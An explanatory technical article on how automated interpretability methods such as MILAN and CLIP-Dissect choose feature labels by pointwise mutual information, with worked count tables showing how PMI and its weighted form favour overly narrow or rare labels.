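# Statistical biases in choosing feature labels by mutual information

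## Features, labels and the table of counts behind every score

Automated interpretability uses software to describe, in short phrases of ordinary language, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. A network computes a very large number of intermediate quantities between its input and output. Researchers want to know what each one tracks, which might be a topic, a grammatical form, or a kind of request that the model refuses. Some methods choose the phrase for each quantity using pointwise mutual information (PMI), a score from information theory that compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. Linguists have used PMI since about 1990 to find word combinations in large bodies of text, and they have learned that its errors are worst when one of the two things is rare. People who audit or monitor a model by reading such phrases face the same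 errors.

### Features, and why there are too many of them

A feature is a scalar quantity inside a network. For each input, such as a sentence or a picture, it takes a single value, called its activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses an equally broad definition that allows any scalar function of the network's inputs. The simplest case is a single neuron. A description for lay readers of *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's set of interpretability tools for its Gemma models, presents features as detectors, so that the sentence "I like cats" activates the feature for words related to cats. This description is helpful, but it assumes that whatever a feature detects has a convenient name, which a labelling method has to establish.

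Single neurons tend to make poor detectors because one neuron often responds to several unrelated contexts. Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents many more features than it has neurons, by letting them overlap. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a feature such as "clown" more plausibly exists as a pattern of many neurons firing together than as a single neuron that fires on pictures of clowns, so the activity of any one neuron bears on many unrelated features.

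To separate such patterns, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the model under study. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form. An encoder takes a vector x of n activations from one place in the model and computes a much longer vector of m features, f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), where σ is a function that sets low values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as W_dec·f(x) + b_dec. Training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt vector and, in the paper's version, the number of nonzero features, so a small number of active features has to account for each input. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, He and colleagues trained sets of 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for an average of 80 or 160 active at a time.

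That release covers three sites in every layer, and Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so the wider sets alone contain about 5.5 million features. For Google DeepMind's newer tools, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends sets of 262,000 features to most users. Labelling this many features by hand is impractical. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected 60,000 annotations by having three people describe each of 20,000 neurons in vision models. Doing the same for 5.5 million features would take more than 16 million annotations.

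### How software chooses a label

The automated procedure usually has four steps. A program runs reference data through the network and records the active inputs, those on which the feature's activation exceeds a set threshold. A list of concepts or a language model supplies the candidate set, the labels to consider for the feature. The program then scores each candidate against the feature's activity and keeps the one with the best score.

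Methods differ at every step. For a neuron, the researcher has to choose the activation threshold and might count the strongest 5 percent of activations as active, while many sparse autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature during training. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting evidence about activity takes substantial resources at scale. Many methods work from an exemplar set, a small number of the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. The candidate labels may be single words from a dictionary or whole sentences. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model reads up to ten of the strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations, and writes one sentence. A different model sees only that sentence and an excerpt of text, and predicts whether the feature fires. *Automated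 Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent with separate tools for generating, refining and ranking hypotheses about a feature. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, two methods for vision models, rank their candidates by PMI or a weighted form of it.

In every variation, the score determines the final choice of label. If it favours the wrong kind of label, a good candidate in the set can lose to a worse one.

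### Four numbers

If a label is either true or false of an input, and the feature is either active or inactive on it, every input falls into one of four cells. A score for the label can only combine the number of inputs in each cell.

In an invented example, a feature is active on 1,000 of 1,000,000 text excerpts, or 0.1 percent. This rate is realistic because if 80 out of 65,000 features are active at a time, the average feature is active about 0.12 percent of the time. Label A, "drug dosages", is true of 1,200 excerpts, and the feature is active on 800 of those.

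| | Feature active | Feature not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label A true | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Label A false | 200 | 998,600 | 998,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate of a label is how often it is true over the reference data, here 1,200 in 1,000,000, or 0.0012. Some methods instead use how often people or a language model would use the label at all, which is a different quantity but plays the same role. Recall is the share of the feature's active inputs on which the label is true, 800 out of 1,000, or 0.80. Precision is the share of the label's true inputs on which the feature is active, 800 out of 1,200, or 0.67.

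These definitions are from Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the label as a prediction of the feature's activity. They warn that other papers treat the feature as a classifier for the label, which swaps the two names. Readers comparing results across papers have to check which convention each paper uses.

One more number comes from the totals at the edges of the table. If the label and the feature had nothing to do with each other, the label would be true on 0.12 percent of the active inputs, just as it is on 0.12 percent of all inputs. That comes to 1.2 of the 1,000. In general, the count that one would expect by chance is

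expected count = (inputs where the label is true × inputs where the feature is active) / all inputs.

The observed count for label A is 800, which is 667 times the expected one.

### Four candidate labels

Suppose the candidate set has three more labels for the same feature. Label B, "medicine", is true on 20,000 excerpts, including nearly all of the active ones. Label C, "insulin dosages", is true on only 100. Label D is a surname that appears in just one of the million excerpts, and the feature happens to be active on it.

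| Label | True on | True and active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "drug dosages" | 1,200 | 800 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| B, "medicine" | 20,000 | 950 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| C, "insulin dosages" | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| D, a surname | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

A careful reader would choose label A. A label should let somebody who has not seen the activations predict them, so the natural test is to count that person's mistakes. Predicting activity exactly where the text concerns drug dosages, as label A suggests, misses 200 active inputs and raises 400 false alarms, for 600 mistakes in all. With "medicine" the misses fall to 50, but the false alarms rise to 19,050, because most medical text leaves the feature inactive. With "insulin dosages" there are only 10 false alarms but 910 misses. Label D, the surname, produces 999 misses, which is only one fewer mistake in a million inputs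 than predicting that the feature is never active.

C correctly predicts whether the feature will be active on a text about insulin doses nine times out of ten. It fails when the feature is active and we want to predict what the text is probably about. Neither precision nor recall is a sufficient guide alone, since B is the best label by recall and D is the best by precision.

Oikarinen and colleagues make the same point with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They imagine a neuron that is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Recall gives a perfect score to "pet" but also to "animal", which is too broad. Precision gives a perfect score to "pet" but also to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only "pet" gets a perfect score from a measure that accounts for both kinds of error, such as intersection over union. This is the number of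 inputs where the label is true and the feature is active, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. For the four labels above, it is 0.57 for A, 0.09 for C, 0.05 for B and 0.001 for D, so the highest score goes to the label the careful reader would choose.

### The same table in linguistics

Linguists came to use this table through work on dictionaries. A collocation is a conventional or idiomatic word combination, such as "Red Cross", though Pecina (2005), in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Collocation Extraction Methods*, notes that none of the several definitions is widely accepted. Dictionaries should list collocations because learners cannot work them out from the separate words. In the 1980s, people looked for them by reading printouts with coloured pens. One year of Associated Press news had 666 lines for the word "save", not counting "saved", "saves" or "saving".

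The same table works for pairs of words in a text. Each input becomes a position in the text, and "the label is true" and "the feature is active" become the presence of one word and the presence of the other. An association measure is any formula that turns the counts into a score of how strongly the two words go together. Pecina lists 84 methods for finding collocations, including PMI and the log-likelihood ratio, a test statistic for association.

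Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought PMI into this work, after a conference version the year before. They took the formula from the information theorist Robert Fano and called their version of it the association ratio:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

Here P(x, y) is the probability of seeing x and y together, and P(x) · P(y) is what that probability would be if the two were independent. If the probabilities are estimated from counts, the fraction is the observed count divided by the expected count. The base-2 logarithm gives the score in bits. A score of 0 means the pair occurs exactly as often as expected by chance, and a negative score means it occurs less often. Each additional bit doubles the ratio.

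In 15 million words of Associated Press text from 1987, Church and Hanks counted "doctors" 1,105 times and "nurses" 241 times, and found "nurses" within a short window after "doctors" 30 times. The formula gives an expected count of about 0.02 and a score of 10.7 bits. The word "a" came before "doctors" in the same window 41 times, but "a" is so common that the score is only 0.95 bits. Counting over a window of five words raises every score by the same two bits, so the ranking doesn't change. PMI is appealing because it pushes words like "a" and "is", which would fill a list ranked by raw frequency, to the bottom without anyone having to list words to ignore.

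The same results suggest that a pair containing a rare word can score highly on few occurrences. "Dentists" followed "doctors" only 8 times and "nurses" followed it 30 times, but the pair with "dentists" scored higher, at 11.3, because "dentists" appeared only 44 times in the corpus. Church and Hanks also found the score unstable when counts were very small, and they left out every pair seen five times or fewer, a cut-off they called arbitrary.

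A single score can also hide a lopsided relation. In *Analyzing co-occurrence data*, Gries and Durrant use the example of the verb "regard" and the grammatical pattern found in "regard one thing as another". The verb occurs 99 times in their data and the pattern 687 times. They occur together 80 times, against an expected 0.49, which gives a PMI of 7.35 bits. But 81 percent of the uses of "regard" are in the pattern, while only 12 percent of the uses of the pattern contain "regard". These two shares correspond to the precision and recall of a label, and the PMI would be the same if they were swapped.

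### What PMI makes of the four labels

Applied to the feature that is active on 1,000 of the million excerpts, the formula gives the following scores.

| Label | Observed | Expected | Ratio | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, a surname | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| C, "insulin dosages" | 90 | 0.1 | 900 | 9.81 |
| A, "drug dosages" | 800 | 1.2 | 667 | 9.38 |
| B, "medicine" | 950 | 20 | 47.5 | 5.57 |

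PMI ranks "medicine" last by a wide margin because, like the word "a", the label is true so often that its 950 hits count for relatively little. The top of the table is in the reverse of the order the careful reader wanted. A surname that occurred once, by coincidence, in the right excerpt comes first, and the label that accounts for 800 of the feature's 1,000 active inputs comes third. Gries and Durrant observe that in linguistic work, too, PMI often returns very rare combinations whose parts almost always occur together, including proper names.

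## How MILAN and CLIP-Dissect compute the score

The scores for the four labels came from exact counts over a million excerpts. A labelling method rarely has such counts, because nobody has checked every candidate label against every input. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, which both label neurons in vision models, fill the gap with estimates from other neural networks. Both use PMI in a rearranged form:

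PMI(label, activity) = log p(label | active inputs) − log p(label)

This is the logarithm of the ratio of recall to the base rate, and it gives the same scores as before. Recall depends only on the inputs where the feature is active, so we can estimate it from a sample of them. The base rate also depends on all the other inputs. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect define the base rate differently, and neither uses the share of images on which the label is true.

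### MILAN: what a person would write

In MILAN, the method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, a label can be any English phrase, so Hernandez and colleagues defined both probabilities by what people write. The probability of a label given the active inputs is the probability that someone would use that phrase to describe the images that activate the neuron. The base rate is the probability that someone would use the phrase to describe an arbitrary neuron.

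The procedure starts with an exemplar set, the 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly. A mask on each image marks the regions where the neuron's activation exceeds its 99th percentile. To learn how people describe such sets, the researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise in one sentence everything inside the marked regions. This produced the 60,000 annotations mentioned earlier.

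A captioning model learns from these annotations to predict the description from the images. It is adapted from Show, Attend and Tell, an earlier system that describes single pictures. An image classifier turns each of the 15 images into a list of numbers that represents the marked regions. A decoder then generates the description word by word, and at each step it can give more weight to some images than to others. A separate language model learns the base rate from the text of the annotations alone.

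MILAN could now search for the phrase with the highest PMI, but this search tended to return disfluent strings, because PMI penalises common words such as "the". To fix this, the researchers reduced the penalty with a weight λ:

weighted PMI = log p(label | exemplar set) − λ log p(label)

MILAN sets λ to 0.2 and restricts the candidates to 50 phrases that are probable under the captioning model. A beam search finds these phrases by extending the most promising partial phrases one word at a time and dropping the rest. The weighted score only re-ranks the 50, so a label as far-fetched as the surname in the earlier example could be chosen only if the captioning model made it probable enough to be among them.

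Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) introduced the weighted formula in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images* to stop captioning systems from giving the same bland description to very different pictures. For each image, they took the five most common captions in a training set, such as "a man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court", and kept only those that mentioned an object missing from the image. For 73 percent of images, a captioning model gave at least one of these false captions a higher probability than one of the captions people had written for the image. Penalizing common captions is a reasonable response.

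How large the penalty should be is less clear. Wang and colleagues chose λ separately for nine combinations of captioning model and language model, and the best values ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. The re-ranked captions often added a real detail, such as "beach" or "no parking". In one example, however, re-ranking only changed a "group" of giraffes to a "herd".

### Does the penalty improve MILAN's labels?

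Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN with plain captioning, which picks the phrase with the highest probability given the images, without adjusting for the phrase's base rate. They trained on all networks but one and labelled the neurons of the one left out. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, measured how close each label came to the human annotations. The last column gives the BERTScore between pairs of annotators.

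| Network and training images | Plain captioning | Weighted PMI | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, Places365 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Weighted PMI does better on all four networks, by 0.01 to 0.08. This is direct evidence that the penalty helps, since the two columns differ only in whether the base rate counts.

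MILAN's labels matched the annotators' descriptions more closely than those descriptions matched each other, possibly because a short phrase naming the common theme can be closer to each of three rambling sentences than the sentences are to one another. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that comparing labels with a "correct" description is reliable, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things or to patterns that have no name. The annotators also saw only the exemplar set, so their agreement can't show whether a label is also true of many images on which the neuron is inactive.

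People complain that MILAN's labels are too broad, although PMI's effect on the four labels might suggest they would be too narrow. MILAN's labels average 2.7 words and draw on about 1,000 different words, while the annotators' labels average 4.5 words and draw on about 4,600. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) reports that MILAN gave the label "text" to 168 of 512 neurons in one layer of a vision model. With λ at 0.2, the penalty on common phrases is weak. A phrase half as probable as another given the images must be 32 times rarer overall to get the same score.

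### CLIP-Dissect: choosing from a list of words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no annotations. Its candidate set is a fixed list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It replaces annotators with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image and a text into one vector each, and a larger inner product between the vectors means a better match.

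The program computes this similarity for every reference image and every word on the list. For each image, it then converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. It multiplies each similarity by a constant, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials over the list. The result, p(t | x), is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word t for the image x.

To score a word for a neuron, the program takes the 28 images that activate the neuron most strongly and multiplies the word's probabilities on them:

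p(t | B) = p(t | x₁) × p(t | x₂) × … × p(t | x₂₈)

Here B is the set of 28 images, and the product stands for the probability that the word applies to all of them. The base rate p(t) is the average of this product over all neurons in the same layer, each with its own 28 images. The score is log p(t | B) − λ log p(t), with λ = 0.6.

A product has the drawback that one odd image can ruin a good label. If 27 images show dogs and CLIP gives "dog" a probability of one in a million on the last, the whole product shrinks by a factor of a million. Oikarinen and Weng also had no principled reason to stop at 28 images, since the right number may vary from neuron to neuron. Their soft version of the score treats membership of the set as uncertain. Each image x has a probability m of belonging to it, and contributes the factor

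1 + m × (p(t | x) − 1)

If m is 1, the factor is p(t | x), and if m is 0, the image has no effect. CLIP-Dissect decreases m linearly from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and sets it to zero for the rest. The factor is never smaller than 1 − m, so the hundredth image can't multiply the product by less than 0.03, and the top image can't multiply it by less than 0.002. The soft version uses λ = 1, so the base rate counts in full.

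### Accuracy on neurons of known meaning

In the final layer of an image classifier, each neuron stands for one class, so the right label is the class name. Oikarinen and Weng used this to test their scores on ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For this test, the candidate set was the 1,000 class names rather than the 20,000 words, and the reference data were ImageNet validation images.

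| Score | Neurons with the correct label | Uses a base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% | No |
| Weighted PMI, 28 images | 87.0% | Yes |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | No |
| Soft weighted PMI, 100 images | 95.0% | Yes |

Cosine similarity compares the neuron's activations with CLIP's similarities over all the images. The soft score beats it by 79 percentage points, but most of this gap probably has little to do with PMI. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity fails because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Rank reorder considers only the top 5 percent of images and checks whether CLIP's similarities put them in the same order as the neuron's activations do. It has no base rate and still does slightly better than the 28-image version of PMI.

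When the candidates were the 20,000 words, few neurons had an exact answer on the list, so the test measured how close the chosen word was in meaning to the class name. Both versions of PMI scored about 0.53, and rank reorder scored 0.49. The base rate thus seems to help somewhat, and more with a long list of candidates than a short one. The researchers chose the settings of the 28-image version because they worked best on final-layer neurons of ResNet-50, so its scores may be slightly too high.

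Hidden neurons have no ground-truth labels, so two evaluators rated the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons against the ten most activating images. On average, they found 65.5 percent of the labels to be a good match. In a larger study with paid raters, CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.61 for labels drawn at random from the list. Oikarinen and Weng also found that their labels usually fitted the top 0.1 percent of images well, but that images sampled from the top 1 and 5 percent often showed things only loosely related to the label.

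*CoSy* (2024) tested labels by using an image generator to make new pictures from each one. A label's score is an AUC, the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than an ordinary one, so chance is 0.5. Across four networks, CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.82 and 0.95, while MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65, hardly better than chance. INVERT, a method that selects labels by AUC instead of PMI, scored between 0.85 and 0.96.

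This is good evidence that CLIP-Dissect's labels are related to what the neurons respond to, but weak evidence about whether the labels are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs and its label is "poodle", generated poodles will activate it strongly and the label will pass. Oikarinen and colleagues found this weakness in AUC calculated in this direction. When they removed a random half of a correct label's true inputs, the score dropped noticeably for only about 53 percent of neurons.

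They put weighted PMI through similar checks. When they made a correct label too broad by adding random inputs, its weighted PMI fell for 59 percent of neurons, while its ordinary correlation fell for more than 99 percent. They attribute this to poor settings, such as a small λ, and advise against using weighted PMI in practice because the right λ is hard to know. In a further test on neurons with known concepts, they pooled all neuron-label pairs and measured how reliably the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Weighted PMI reached 0.80, correlation 0.88 and cosine similarity 0.87.

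Cosine similarity did far better here than in the CLIP-Dissect experiment, so the ranking of scores evidently depends a good deal on the set-up. This test compared activations with human labels or with a model's estimate that the concept is present, while the CLIP-Dissect experiment used raw similarities from CLIP. Pooling also requires scores to be comparable across neurons, which isn't necessary for picking the best label for each neuron.

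### When the base rate counts phrases

MILAN's base rate measures how often annotators use a phrase, which can differ greatly from how often what it describes occurs. Nearly every photograph contains shadows, but few people would mention them when summarising a set of pictures, so the phrase "shadows" has a low base rate. If the captioning model gives it a fair probability for some neuron, its PMI will be high, even though the label is true of almost every image that leaves the neuron inactive. If the base rate were counted over images instead, the PMI would be close to zero.

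A subtler problem arises when two words mean the same thing. Suppose 2 percent of neurons respond to dogs. Annotators describe such a neuron as "dog" 60 percent of the time and as "canine" 3 percent of the time, and they use neither word for other neurons. The base rates are then 0.012 for "dog" and 0.0006 for "canine".

| Phrase | Probability given dog images | Base rate | PMI in bits | Weighted PMI, λ = 0.2 |
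|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.60 | 0.012 | 5.64 | 0.54 |
| "canine" | 0.03 | 0.0006 | 5.64 | −2.92 |
| "dog", if also used for other furry animals | 0.60 | 0.024 | 4.64 | 0.34 |

PMI scores "dog" and "canine" equally, although annotators prefer "dog" by twenty to one. PMI measures only how much more likely a word is for a dog neuron than for neurons in general, and both words are 50 times more likely. A small change in either word's probabilities then decides which one wins. If annotators also write "dog" for neurons that respond to furry animals of all kinds, its base rate doubles and "canine" wins by one bit. "Canine" also wins by one bit if the language model estimates its base rate at half the true value. That error is easy to make because the word would appear only about 36 times in 60,000 annotations.

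For some purposes the tie is an advantage. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied language models that answer multiple-choice questions. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so "bathtub" gets much of it, and "whirlpool bath" can score lower than a wrong option that is a common phrase. Dividing by the base rate corrects for how common each phrase is. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2 to 58.0 percent, but on HellaSwag, where the model picks the right continuation of a text, accuracy fell from 57.6 to 53.5 percent.

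Holtzman and colleagues wanted a valid answer to score highest however unusual its wording. Readers of feature labels usually want the plainest wording, so PMI discards useful information about which word people would choose. Holtzman and colleagues also found that estimates of a string's overall probability "vary wildly", partly because many answers are extremely rare on the web. They got better results by measuring the base rate within a domain, for example how likely an answer is to follow the word "because". MILAN does something similar by training its language model only on descriptions of neurons.

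Length affects the score for the same reason. A language model computes the probability of a phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so every added word lowers both terms of the score. Suppose that after "dog" the captioning model gives "with fur" a probability of 0.01, and the language model, which has no images, gives it 0.001. The longer label gains 3.3 bits of PMI, although it describes almost the same images.

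At MILAN's setting of λ = 0.2, both effects reverse. "Dog" scores more than 3 bits higher than "canine", and adding "with fur" lowers the label's score by 4.6 bits. An addition with a base rate of 0.001 raises the score only if the captioning model gives it a probability above about 0.25. This may partly explain why MILAN's labels are so short, though searching for the most probable phrases would favour short ones anyway.

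Short labels can leave out a lot. Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024), in *MAMI*, retrained MILAN and tried to improve it on long descriptions. The annotations they used average four or five words, but the longest have 47. MILAN labelled one neuron "Roofs and roofs", although an annotator had listed the tops of buildings, windows, part of a pizza, the arm of a shirt and several other things.

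### When the base rate comes from the other neurons

CLIP-Dissect's base rate has nothing to do with how people write. It is an average over the layer, so the label of one neuron depends on what the other neurons respond to. At λ = 1, the setting of the soft version, the published formula simplifies to

score = log(number of neurons in the layer) + log(this neuron's share of the label)

where the share is p(t | B) for this neuron divided by the sum of p(t | B) over all neurons in the layer. The score is at its maximum when the label fits this neuron and no other. In a layer of 1,000 neurons the maximum is 9.97 bits. If a label fits n neurons equally well and fits the rest not at all, each of them loses log₂ n bits. For example, 118 of the ImageNet classes in Oikarinen and Weng's test are dog breeds. If "dog" fitted all 118 of those neurons equally, its score on each would be only 3.1 bits.

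This is the right behaviour for the final layer, where every class has its own neuron and a label that fits many neurons is almost certainly too broad. The test that produced the 95.0 percent therefore suits this base rate unusually well. In a hidden layer, several neurons may respond to the same thing. If 50 of them respond to stripes, "stripes" loses 5.6 bits on every one, and a poorer label that fits only one of them can score higher.

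Something like this may contribute to an error that Oikarinen and Weng report, in which CLIP-Dissect labeled an early-layer neuron "zebra" when it probably just detects stripes. They attribute the error to CLIP-Dissect failing to distinguish a pattern from objects that often have it. Both causes could easily contribute.

A fixed list also makes wordings compete again, because the probabilities on each image must add up to 1 over the list, so near-synonyms lower one another's probabilities. Suppose adding a synonym halves a label's probability on every image. Over 28 images, the product falls by 28 bits. The base rate falls by the same amount, but at λ = 0.6 this offsets only 16.8 bits, so the synonym lowers the label's score by 11.2 bits. At λ = 1 the two changes would cancel.

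### How much depends on the reference images

Both terms of the score also depend on the images the program runs through the network. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the final-layer test with other reference data, including Broden, a collection that earlier researchers had labelled pixel by pixel, and CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 everyday categories.

| Reference images | Soft weighted PMI | Weighted PMI, 28 images | Rank reorder |
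|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 95.0% | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Broden | 70.5% | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-100 training | 46.2% | 23.8% | 36.3% |

The network and the candidate labels are the same in every row. With CIFAR-100, the soft score labels fewer than half of the neurons correctly, though it is still the best of the three. Its accuracy is low because, if the reference data contain no herons, the images that most activate a heron neuron show something else. In one case they showed dolphins and dinosaurs.

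CLIP-Dissect still identified that neuron as the little blue heron. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, yet the method named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. In a table of counts, the correct label would have an observed count of zero for each of these neurons, so PMI would rule it out. But CLIP's probabilities are never exactly zero. CLIP may give "heron" a slightly higher probability for a picture of a dolphin than for most pictures. The score compares that slightly higher probability with the average over other neurons, so "heron" can get the highest score even if none of the images shows one.

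This ability is useful when the reference data have gaps, but a wrong label can be chosen in the same way, and the score doesn't show whether the chosen label is right. With CIFAR-100, more than half of the labels were wrong even though the candidates always included the right one, which may not be the case for a hidden neuron.

### Who still selects labels by PMI

In work from 2025 and 2026, PMI appears mostly where researchers reuse CLIP-Dissect. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) applies the soft score to a model that reads mammograms, using a candidate set suited to the task. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses it to follow how concepts develop through the layers of vision transformers, and keeps only labels that score above a threshold. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) labels neurons with the soft score, then averages the scores of the chosen labels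 to measure how interpretable the neurons are. Such a threshold or average can help detect neurons for which no label stands out, but not labels chosen because their base rates were too low, since those labels also have high scores.

*How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) adapts CLIP-Dissect from images to text. It replaces CLIP with a text encoder to name the variables behind survey answers, and uses the adapted method as a baseline. This version keeps the soft score's original settings but averages its ranking with the one from rank reorder.

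Other recent vision methods don't use PMI. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses a fixed set of concepts, as CLIP-Dissect does, but scores them by their average cosine similarity to groups of highly activating image patches. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a captioning model to describe image patches and adapts an automated scoring procedure from work on language models. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) matches features to words by cosine similarity and warns that a broad word such as "mammal" can match both a cat feature and a dog feature. To filter out such cases, it accepts a label only if the label's similarity is more than twice the runner-up's.

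## What PMI rewards when the counts are exact

Better estimates would remove many of the errors described so far. More annotations would bring the estimated base rate of "canine" closer to its true value, and reference images that include herons would help to label a heron neuron. But even with unlimited reference data and every candidate label checked against every input, PMI would still tend to choose labels that are too narrow, because the formula ignores how much of a feature's activity a label accounts for.

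### PMI ranks labels by precision

The last section wrote PMI as the logarithm of recall divided by the base rate. The same quantity has another form:

PMI(label, activity) = log precision − log p(active)

Here p(active) is the share of all inputs on which the feature is active. It is the same for every candidate label of a given feature, so ranking the labels by PMI is the same as ranking them by precision. In the running example p(active) is 0.001, so each label's PMI is 9.97 bits plus the logarithm of its precision. That logarithm is 0 for the surname, which has a precision of 1, −0.15 bits for "insulin dosages", −0.58 for "drug dosages" and −4.40 for "medicine".

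Recall doesn't appear in this form of PMI. A hypothetical fifth label, "insulin dosages for children", is true on 10 excerpts, and the feature is active on 9 of them. Its precision is 0.90, the same as for "insulin dosages", so its PMI is also 9.81 bits, even though it accounts for only 9 active inputs and "insulin dosages" accounts for 90.

More data would probably remove the surname from the top of the list, since a coincidence that happened once is unlikely to keep happening. But it would not move "drug dosages" above "insulin dosages". If the feature really is active on 90 percent of texts about insulin doses and on 67 percent of texts about drug doses in general, PMI will rank the narrower label higher however many texts we count.

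This will happen with almost any label that has parts. Suppose the 100 insulin excerpts are all among the 1,200 about drug dosages. The feature is active on 710 of the other 1,100, a precision of 0.65. The precision of the whole label, 0.67, is the average of 0.90 and 0.65, weighted by the number of excerpts, so it must lie between them. However we divide a label, at least one part is more precise than the whole, unless all the parts are equally precise. A longer candidate set can therefore make PMI's choice worse. Going from a few hundred labels to 20,000 words, or to every possible English phrase, adds many narrower labels, any of which could score higher than the right one.

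The problem is severe for features that respond to several unrelated things. If a feature is active on every text about chess and every text about tax law, and on nothing else, the labels "chess" and "tax law" both get the highest possible PMI, even though each leaves out the other topic. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such cases as a common way for real labels to fail. They describe the neuron as active on one concept or another, and consider a label that names only one of them too specific.

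### Recall has the opposite fault

A method could instead rank labels by recall, p(label | active inputs), without any base rate. This never penalises a label for being too general. A wider label is still true on every input where the narrower one was, so its recall is at least as high. "Medicine" has a recall of 0.95 and "drug dosages" has 0.80, and "text" would rank above both with a recall of 1.

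In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) describe this fault in programs that reply to messages. The programs chose the reply with the highest probability given the message, and "I don't know" is fairly probable after almost any message. For the message "How old are you?", a model trained on film subtitles ranked "I don't know" well above "Twenty-five". To discourage such replies, Li and colleagues subtracted λ times the logarithm of the reply's overall probability from the logarithm of its probability given the message. This gives the weighted PMI that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use for labels.

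### What λ controls

Li and colleagues also used Bayes' theorem to rewrite the weighted score in a way that makes λ easier to understand. For labels, the derivation starts from the base rate. Recall times p(active) is the share of all inputs on which the label is true and the feature is active. Dividing this by precision gives the share on which the label is true:

base rate = recall × p(active) / precision

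For "drug dosages" this is 0.80 × 0.001 / 0.67, or 0.0012, as before. Substituting it into the weighted score gives

weighted PMI = log recall − λ log(base rate)
= (1 − λ) log recall + λ log precision − λ log p(active)

The last term is the same for every label of a given feature and doesn't affect the ranking. What remains is a weighted average of log recall and log precision, with λ as the weight on precision. At λ = 0 the score ranks by recall, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PMI and ranks by precision. The four labels score as follows, in bits:

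| Label | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "drug dosages" | −0.32 | **1.62** | **5.50** | 8.41 | 9.38 |
| B, "medicine" | **−0.07** | 1.05 | 3.31 | 5.01 | 5.57 |
| C, "insulin dosages" | −3.47 | −0.82 | 4.50 | **8.49** | 9.81 |
| D, a surname | −9.97 | −5.98 | 1.99 | 7.97 | **9.97** |

"Medicine" scores highest when λ is below about 0.06, "drug dosages" from there to about 0.88, "insulin dosages" from 0.88 to about 0.98, and the surname above that. A careful reader would choose "drug dosages", which scores highest over most of the range, including at MILAN's 0.2 and at the 0.6 that CLIP-Dissect uses in its 28-image version.

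This is partly luck, because the example has no close rivals to "drug dosages". At λ = 0.2, recall counts four times as much as precision, so a label with twice the recall of another scores higher unless its precision is less than a sixteenth as high. For example, a label that is true on all 1,000 active excerpts and 2,600 others would score higher than "drug dosages", although a reader who used it to predict activity would make 2,600 mistakes instead of 600.

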